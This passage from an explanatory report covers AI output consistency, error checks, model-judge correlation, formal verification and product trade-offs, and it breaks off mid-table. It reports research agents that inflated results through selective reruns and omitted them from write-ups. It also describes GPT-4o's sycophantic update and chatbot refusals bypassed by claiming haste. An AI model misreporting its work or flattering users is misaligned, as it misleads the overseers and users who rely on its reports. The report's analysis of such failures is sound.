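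The study used one software setup for each set of tasks, and 26 is a small number. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. But other tests of repeated runs, some with newer models, also find large gaps. In the study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of computer tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% every time. It behaved like Steady on the 36% it always completed and the 22% it never completed, and more like Erratic on the remaining 42%.

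Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 long professional tasks. It passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time. They also ran five models on 50 of these tasks and sorted each result into pass, partial or fail. The share of tasks on which a model's results fell into more than one band ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet 4.6. In the command-line tests, which included newer models, 68 of 180 recorded passes came from tasks that the agent did not pass every time.

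Repeated runs also showed that a single run can mislead. When repeated runs did not reproduce a recorded pass, their average score was lower than the recorded one, as one would expect if luck had contributed to it. A product demonstration chosen because it went well has the same bias. Five runs are also a small number. In a separate set of runs on the 87 tasks, only 25% of Sonnet's results varied, even though the 50 tasks were a sample of those 87. A task with a true success rate of about 55% would still succeed five times in a row one time in 20.

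How much consistency a product needs depends on whether a person reviews its output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but is unacceptable if it acts alone. Their argument assumes the reviewer notices the failures, and the earlier experiments on overreliance suggest that many people won't.

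### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested whether such gaps persist on easy questions. They used 544 questions that need no expertise, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A model answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance of getting all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, or 16 right answers in a row.

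| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | 16 attempts across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on one attempt but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Small differences between models also grew large, with Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt and by 29.4 points across a family.

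The causes differ between models. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get 16 right in a row only about 70% of the time. It did much better because, like Steady, it failed the same few questions almost every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Users could learn little even from steady failures. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants, and among the top 12 models, most four-question families with any failure had only one. A user who saw a model miscount one picture could therefore not conclude that it would miscount a similar one. Broader patterns were more useful. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers, so a user would have good reason to check the model's reading of images more often.

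The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. Individual reviewers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with 86%.

Longer reasoning can make a model somewhat more consistent. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its family pass^4 rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 67% to 70% on images. GPT-6 Astra gained 2.5 points overall from extra reasoning. A team should measure the gain on its own tasks before paying for longer reasoning on every request.

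### Consistent errors and useful variety

An agent that makes the same mistake on every attempt can look dependable to anyone who compares only its reports. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents factory quality-control projects in which some checks showed that the planned analysis would be invalid. In 18 of the 97 tasks, the agent had to switch to a different analysis. Eleven of the 13 agents failed each of those 18 tasks at least once in three attempts. In 216 of 234 first attempts, the agents calculated how well the process met its specifications, even though the data had shown that the process was too unstable for the result to mean anything.

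Some tasks call for varied output. Someone who asks for ten café names wants ten different ones, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent doing creative work need not follow the same steps on every run. Too little variation can also be an error, for example when researchers use models to stand in for survey respondents. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave the same answer to reworded versions of a question about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models tested did so 100% of the time. A team therefore has to decide what should stay fixed. A travel assistant might suggest different restaurants each time but should always give the same visa rules.

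### Showing users several answers

A product can show variation between answers instead of hiding it. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's answers. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which the researchers counted as correct, or Germany. They then answered three questions about the content.

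People who saw conflicting passages considered the AI less capable, and several said the conflict had made them read more carefully. They also scored higher on the three questions after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how many of the passages were correct. The unadjusted scores were similar whether the passages agreed or not, so the benefit depends on the statistical model. It was clear with two passages but not with three, where some people followed the majority.

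Passages that agreed with each other persuaded people even when the passages were wrong. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Where passages conflicted, the AI's answer is the one most of them gave.

| Passages | Switched to the AI's right answer | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three that conflicted | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

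Conflicting answers made people less willing to follow the AI, but by about the same amount whether its majority answer was right or wrong. On this measure, the conflict did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The groups were small and everyone answered the same question, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

A second answer also doubles the computation and gives the user more to read. A product could limit the reading by always generating two answers but showing both only when they disagree. This uses the same signal as the sampling-based confidence estimates described earlier. Users would then need to know that a single answer means only that two attempts agreed.

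## Checking outputs with tests, proofs, other models and people

Two attempts by one model can agree because both contain the same mistake. Evidence from outside the model can expose that mistake, but many checks depend on the model. The table lists the common checks, roughly from least to most independent of the model.

| Check | What judges the output | How a mistake can survive |
|---|---|---|
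| The model's own report | The same model | The report repeats it |
| Review by a second model | A model trained on similar data | Both models make it |
| Running tests | What the program does | The model also wrote the tests |
| Recomputing figures | Arithmetic on the original data | The model chose the wrong data or formula |
| Machine-checked proof | A small checking program | The model also wrote the statement to be proved |
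| Review by a person | The person's own knowledge | The answer persuades the person |

### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 10% of them are wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong outputs but also rejects 5% of the right ones.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

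Of the 875 outputs that pass, 20 are wrong, or 2.3%. In general:

$$\text{wrong share of passed outputs}=\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-f)}$$

Here $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ is the share of wrong outputs that the check catches, and $f$ is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

The check removes most of the errors, but someone has to deal with 125 rejected outputs, 36% of which were correct. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, the same check leaves errors in 0.2% of passed outputs, but 86% of its rejections are false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, so a check that suited a weak model may need a lower false alarm rate when the model improves.

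### The model's own report

Agents often finish a task by summarising what they did and how well it worked. This summary comes from the same model as the work, so it needs checking too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for training language models. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen.

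Both agents reported inflated results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. If scores vary randomly around a method's true level, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

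The write-ups contained little that was directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence might have found nothing wrong. But they described the new methods in detail without making clear that these had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. The researchers had to examine the results themselves. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training slower. The 35% figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements outside the task's scope.

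This was a single research problem, so it can't show how often agents overstate their results in ordinary work. But it is a good reason for a product to keep an agent's full logs, because a reviewer can't recompute a result from a summary.

### Review by a second model

A second model can read almost any output in seconds, but it helps only if it recognises the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

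Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, which would make models that were right appear to share a mistake. Some probably comes from tempting wrong options, which would also mislead a checker. Suppose a second model checks the first by answering each question itself and approving the answers that match its own. If it also gets half of the first model's missed questions wrong, it will approve 30% of the first model's errors at the 60% rate of agreement, compared with 17% if wrong answers were random.

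Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. A team that checks one model's output with another company's model may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

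Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the errors that get past two checkers:

$$\text{missed by both}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of wrong outputs that each checker misses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same outputs. Across 15 open models that judged whether claims were true, the correlation for written verdicts averaged about 0.25.

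The next table shows the earlier example with a second check of the same quality added, assuming the checks' false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

| Checks | Wrong outputs passed | Right outputs rejected | Wrong share of passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Two, correlation 0 | 4 | 88 | 0.5% |
| Two, correlation 0.25 | 8 | 77 | 1.0% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |

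Even a correlation of 0.25 doubles the number of errors that get past both checks.

Choosing a checker from a different model family, a common remedy, had little effect in these tests. Gorbett and colleagues also used two methods to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With the first, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team should first look for a checker that catches many errors and only then consider who made it.

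Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it or contradicted it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel of $k$ judges is worth:

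$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

If the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

This comparison is a little unfair to panels. Kohli identified the best judge after seeing the results, and it was not always the same model, whereas a team has to choose in advance. Kohli also counted the answer most of 100 people had chosen as correct, so some of the shared errors may come from sentences that models consistently read differently from people. Human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same measure, so people share errors too, though apparently fewer.

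### Checkers built into products

A product can send a question to several models and show the user where their answers agree. Kohli found that when all nine judges gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. When the judges disagreed, the majority was right about 63% of the time. Agreement was therefore informative, but a product that marked the unanimous verdicts "verified" would have been wrong about one in eleven of them.

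A claim checker splits an answer into separate claims and has a model look for evidence for or against each one. It can miss errors at both steps. If it finds 88% of the claims, as PaperTrail's method did on one set of scientific texts, and catches 75% of the false claims it finds, it will catch only 66% of all false claims. The 75% is plausible for a difficult task. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which model judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written descriptions of what software should do.

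These measurements come from research systems, and a product may do better or worse. A checker's results in one subject may not carry over to another. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A team should therefore test any checker it buys on its own product's outputs.

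A product can also check for contradictions, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, but a model that never contradicts itself passes the test however often it is wrong. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs both also accept the true claim. The test exposes those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, where both models accept only the false claim.

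### Tests and recomputed figures

When a developer runs code, the result depends on what the code does, however convincing it looks. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that tests are easy to trust because they produce a bug report that a person can understand. But passing tests only shows that a program is right on the inputs tried. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

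Developers can try far more inputs with fuzzing, in which software generates inputs automatically and checks for crashes. But a program that gives a wrong answer usually keeps running, so fuzzing may miss the error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for behaviour that breaks the unwritten rules of how a program should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

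Testing outputs for errors requires a source of correct answers, such as an existing program that does the same job. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an AI-written interpreter for part of the Python programming language. The developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both it and the standard interpreter. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

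Tests are less independent when the model that wrote the code also wrote them. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders over £50, but the model writes code that also gives free delivery at exactly £50. If its test makes the same mistake, the code will pass. Someone who knows the rule has to write the test or at least read it.

Similarly, recomputing a figure checks the arithmetic but not whether the inputs are the right ones. If an AI-written report gives sales growth of 12%, from £50 million to £56 million, anyone can confirm the percentage. But if the £56 million includes a business that the company bought during the year, the growth figure is misleading even though the arithmetic is right. A reviewer could catch this from the sales records but not from the report's own figures.

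### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do for most programs. Someone writes the property to be proved, called the specification, in a formal language. The model writes a proof, and a separate program, the checker, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for experts to examine closely.

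People can use a proof that nobody has read if software has checked it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of machine-checked proof in 11 days. The theorem takes one line: no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can compare that line with the formal statement and let the software check the proof.

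Stating what software should do is harder. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team began with existing fuzz tests and turned each into a claim that, for every input under 64 MB, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

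EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude produced no-crash proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. During the work, Claude also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET.

The proofs establish that these programs cannot crash in those ways, assuming a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, a simplified description of Linux, and a program that does one thing at a time. Faults could still come from several threads running at once, code loaded while the program runs, or hardware errors.

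The proofs also don't show that the programs give the right results. A library that displayed every photograph upside down could still satisfy the no-crash property. To rule out such errors, someone has to specify the correct output. The project did this in one case by proving that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives an example of errors outside a proof. Ten AI agents had written a compression library and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. In April 2026 a Claude agent attacked the library with more than 105 million fuzzing runs and found no memory faults in the library's own code.

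It did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the software that runs every Lean program, Lean being the language of the proofs. The other was in the library's code for opening archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as exabytes of data could crash that code.

A specification can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that specialises in formal verification, describe an AI tool that had to formalise the deliberately false step that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$. The right answer is 45. The tool's version required $x$ to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x=5$, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They also cite an agent for which 89.5% of formal statements were valid code but only 60.5% had the intended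 meaning.

People therefore still have to review the specification. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the main human bottleneck was producing definitions and theorem statements that people could audit, and most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until they were easy to read. A 2025 announcement presented the main components of another system as formally verified, and Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, describes known limits and newly discovered gaps in that system. Keles wants engineers to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

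Nobody can write a useful specification for much of what chatbots produce. A proof could show that a summary has fewer than 200 words, but not that it is fair to the original.

### Review by people

A person can judge whether an output meets a need that nobody has written down, and can use knowledge that the model lacks. But reviewers who see the model's answer first may defer to it, and working out their own answer first uses up much of the time the model was meant to save.

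Reviewers may also become less careful when errors are rare. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer will read 99 good outputs for every bad one, and each good one is a reason to trust the next. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors who had first disagreed with the AI were more likely to accept its wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high. The experiment did not isolate the effect of rare errors, but it suggests how a long run of good outputs could make reviewers less careful.

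If reviewers relax when a model improves, they could cancel the benefit of the better model. Suppose a new model lowers the error rate from 10% to 5%, but reviewers catch 60% of errors instead of 80%. With either model, 2% of all outputs are errors that reviewers miss. A team can check for this by adding outputs with known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Reviewers can also have too much to read. Theorem's *lf-lean* uses this to argue for automated proofs, which the company develops. Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have roughly doubled, from about 800 for each of the 2025 and 2026 editions to 1,665 on its public list for 2027. If three members of its 99-person committee had to read each paper, each member's share would rise from about 24 papers to 50, though outside reviewers do some of the work.

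According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The conference adopted several rules in response:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- Authors must disclose substantial use of AI. Reviewers may use it too, but remain responsible for their judgements.
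- An author must explain each paper in a video of about 20 to 30 minutes, which only reviewers can see.

Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Watching the talk is quicker than reading a long proof, but it tests the author's understanding rather than the proof, so reviewers could reject a correct result because its author explains it badly.

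The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. The limit of five papers did not keep the total within that range. The organisers describe the rules as experiments. Authors won't learn the committee's decisions until February 2027.

A product team can reduce reviewers' work by sending them only the outputs that an automatic check rejects. In the first example, reviewers would read 125 outputs instead of 1,000 and could restore the 45 good ones, but they would never see the 20 wrong outputs that passed. The team also needs to review a random sample of passed outputs to estimate how many errors get through. A sample of 100 would contain only about two errors on average, so a reliable estimate would require several hundred outputs.

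## What these features cost and the pressure to ship fast

Reading several hundred outputs to measure an error rate can take a specialist days, and the other trust features also cost money, take time or make users less satisfied. The product team sees these drawbacks immediately, but the benefit is harm that doesn't happen, often to people the team would never have heard from.

### What the features cost

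As described earlier, repeatable output slows servers, sources and pauses take up users' time, and detailed evidence can make a product harder to use. Confidence estimates based on repeated sampling can also be expensive (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025). Suppose a product answers a million questions a day at 1 cent each. Generating ten answers to every question and comparing their meanings would raise the daily bill from $10,000 to about $100,000, plus the cost of the comparisons. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (*Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, 2025) matched the error detection of Farquhar and colleagues' method with 59% of the samples, which would reduce the bill to about $59,000. A team could reduce it further, to about $19,000, by taking ten samples only for the 10% of questions where a mistake would matter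 most.

The samples can run at the same time, so the delay doesn't have to grow tenfold. But the product can't show a confidence figure until the slowest sample is ready and the software has compared them all.

Labelling answers takes expert time. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points either way, a team needs about 460 labelled answers. At 10 minutes each, that is about 76 hours of work for one subject in one language, and experts have to label a new set of answers for each new model. Models can do some labelling cheaply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations to have a model mark which replies were refusals. It is harder to use a model to judge whether a dose or a filing deadline is right, because it may make the same mistake as the model that gave the answer.

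### What users think of a missing answer

Declining to answer can also make a product less popular. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 599 US adults to rate their satisfaction with 18 AI responses on a scale of 1 to 5. One group saw nine right answers and nine deliberately false ones. In the other groups, the AI declined to answer two or four of the 18 questions, with or without a short reason, such as having found conflicting information.

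Participants were most satisfied with right answers. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the right ones. Satisfaction with refusals averaged about 1.2 when the AI gave no reason. Giving a reason raised this to 1.91 when the AI declined twice, but only to 1.41 when it declined four times, which was not a significant improvement. Average satisfaction over all 18 responses was 3.21 with two explained refusals and 3.38 with none, a barely significant difference.

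Refusing didn't make the AI's other answers seem more accurate, but participants had no reason to think they were, because the researchers had removed equal numbers of right and wrong answers to make room for the refusals. A product that refused questions it would have answered wrongly would deserve more credit, but users might not give it. The published averages imply satisfaction scores of roughly 3.8 for right answers and 3.0 for false ones. If both explained refusals had replaced false answers, average satisfaction would still have been only about 3.25, even though the share of right answers among those given would have risen from 50% to 56%.

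Participants who most wanted definite answers in life gave lower ratings to systems that refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so the users who complain most about refusals may be among those who need refusals. Refusals are probably more valuable to all users than they appeared in the experiment, because participants had not asked the questions themselves and lost nothing by believing a false answer.

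Kireyev used logs of real conversations to study what users did after a model refused a request. The same model sometimes refused one request and answered a nearly identical one, so Kireyev could compare users' reactions without running an experiment. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The study mostly covered old models refusing risky requests, so users might react differently to "I don't know". In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, users seemed to write more after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users retrying the request, so another message isn't always a good sign.

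Declining to answer also withholds right answers, because no model can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, that removes 39 right ones along with about 20 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a missing right one. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model would withhold about 28% of its right answers.

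Yona and colleagues, two of whom work at Google Research, write that model providers are often unwilling to accept this loss. They recommend that models keep the information by giving uncertain answers with an honest hedge, but a hedge can also hurt a product's ratings. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, the experiment on first-person hedges mentioned earlier, hedges made users' own answers more accurate. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), they also made users less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it. A team that judged the product by users' confidence would therefore choose the version without hedges, even though its users got more answers wrong.

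### What ratings and A/B tests miss

Product teams often choose between two versions with an A/B test, which gives each version to a different group of users. The team then compares what the software can record within days, such as ratings, clicks and return visits. These measures can miss factual errors, because a user may give a thumbs-up in September to an answer with the wrong voter registration deadline and learn of the mistake in November or never.

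The harm may also fall on someone who isn't a user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with its users, became less willing to repair that conflict. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return, but these measures left out the other person in the conflict.

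A team that tracks only its overall rating can miss even the errors that users notice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app concerned elections or voting. If a third of those contained an error and every affected user complained, the complaints would come from only 0.17% of US conversations, which is probably too few to noticeably change the overall rating.

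According to Kireyev, a business that rents a model often can't adjust how readily the model refuses requests. Switching to another provider's model also changes style, speed and price, so an A/B test of the two models would not show how much of the difference was due to refusals.

There is little direct evidence on why product teams leave trust features out. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) draws on interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology organisations about using language models in their work. Participants considered whether a model could be a tool under clear human control or would be more like a teammate with shared or unclear responsibility. This helps to explain where teams want human review, but not whether deadlines or ratings lead them to drop confidence figures or sources. The incentives described here make such decisions likely but don't show how common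 they are. The GPT-4o release is unusually well documented because OpenAI published its own account.

### The GPT-4o release and rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

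Automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who try each model by hand before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's rules for model behaviour discourage it.

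OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. If so, user approval helped cause the sycophancy and then helped the update pass review. A test of whether the model agreed with false statements would have been a better check, because a model can't pass it by pleasing users.

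The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer to try new versions before launch. It also committed to blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. A team can test for a problem regularly and still ship products that have it if no test result would delay the launch.

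This is the company's own account. The company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and gave no figures for how many people acted on bad advice.

### Chatbots and voting rules

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a study of seven AI products' answers about the 2026 US midterm elections. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study, and the researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an inaccurate or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

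Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Although a blank response avoids giving a false deadline, the voter still has to find the correct date elsewhere.

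A separate test suggests that the overall error rate is about right. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found that 6% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate and another 6% were outdated. ISD judged that all of these could seriously mislead voters. A further 16% were incomplete or unclear.

McQue (2026) reported the nonprofit's findings for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's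 answers there with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

The objection matters for the claim that Claude did worst, because a fair ranking should test each product as voters use it. The nonprofit's comparison is some evidence against the objection, but it was internal and described the results only as "comparable", without giving figures. Even if Anthropic is right, the result should worry any business that builds on the developer interface. Such a business can't assume that its users get the consumer app's safeguards, so it has to test the product it will release.

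NPR also ran its own test, in which five chatbots declined at first to say whom to vote for. Telling them that the user was "in a hurry" got around most of the refusals, and after two or three prompts all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to some of the imaginary voters. OpenAI objected that most people don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic's figures partly support that, since requests about whom or what to vote for appeared in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations.

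A team can fix one topic at a time. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a plan to show voting information from Democracy Works, an outside organisation, when Americans ask ChatGPT how to vote. The study can't show whether this explains ChatGPT's lower error rate, but adding a reliable source for one high-stakes topic is much cheaper than checking everything.

### The case for shipping first

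The strongest argument for an early release is that real use exposes faults that tests miss. OpenAI makes this point in its account of the rollback. Within two days of public use, the company recognised a problem that its review had let through. But some of its testers had already sensed that something was off, and a trial with volunteers might have revealed the problem while exposing fewer people. Discovering the voting errors didn't require a public release either, since PBS had reported in 2024 that chatbots were prone to sending voters to polling places that didn't exist.

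Waiting for a better model can also reduce errors more than adding a feature to a weak one. Yona and colleagues argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from encoding more facts in models, rather than from making models better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. On the AA-Omniscience test described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5. None of the warnings or confidence displays in the experiments above reduced users' mistakes by that much.

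Many trust features have had small effects in tests. For example, none of the uncertainty displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tried made people significantly more accurate. A team that delayed a launch to add one might gain nothing. This is a good argument against weak features, but not against features that let users see for themselves whether an answer is right, such as a route drawn on a maze or an official page for a voting deadline.

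Delaying a release also means users go without a useful product. Suppose a tool handles 100,000 tasks a week and saves 5 minutes on each, but 2% of its answers are wrong and nobody checks them. A safeguard would take four weeks to build.

| Loss per error | Average loss per task | Net effect per task | Effect of four weeks without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes saved | 20,000 hours saved |
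| 250 minutes | 5 minutes | None | None |
| 300 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 minute lost | About 6,700 hours lost |

With the smaller loss, users are better off if the team ships immediately and adds the safeguard later, but with the largest, they would be better off if the team waited until the safeguard was ready. This calculation assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, which is reasonable for minutes of office work but not for a lost vote or an overdose.

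### Do better models make people careless?

One objection to shipping fast is that people check less as models improve, so the harm stays the same. That depends on how much accuracy improves compared with how much checking falls. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, and users respond by checking 5% of answers instead of 60%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every check of a wrong answer catches the error.

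| Situation | Answers that are wrong | Answers checked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 60% | 4.0% |
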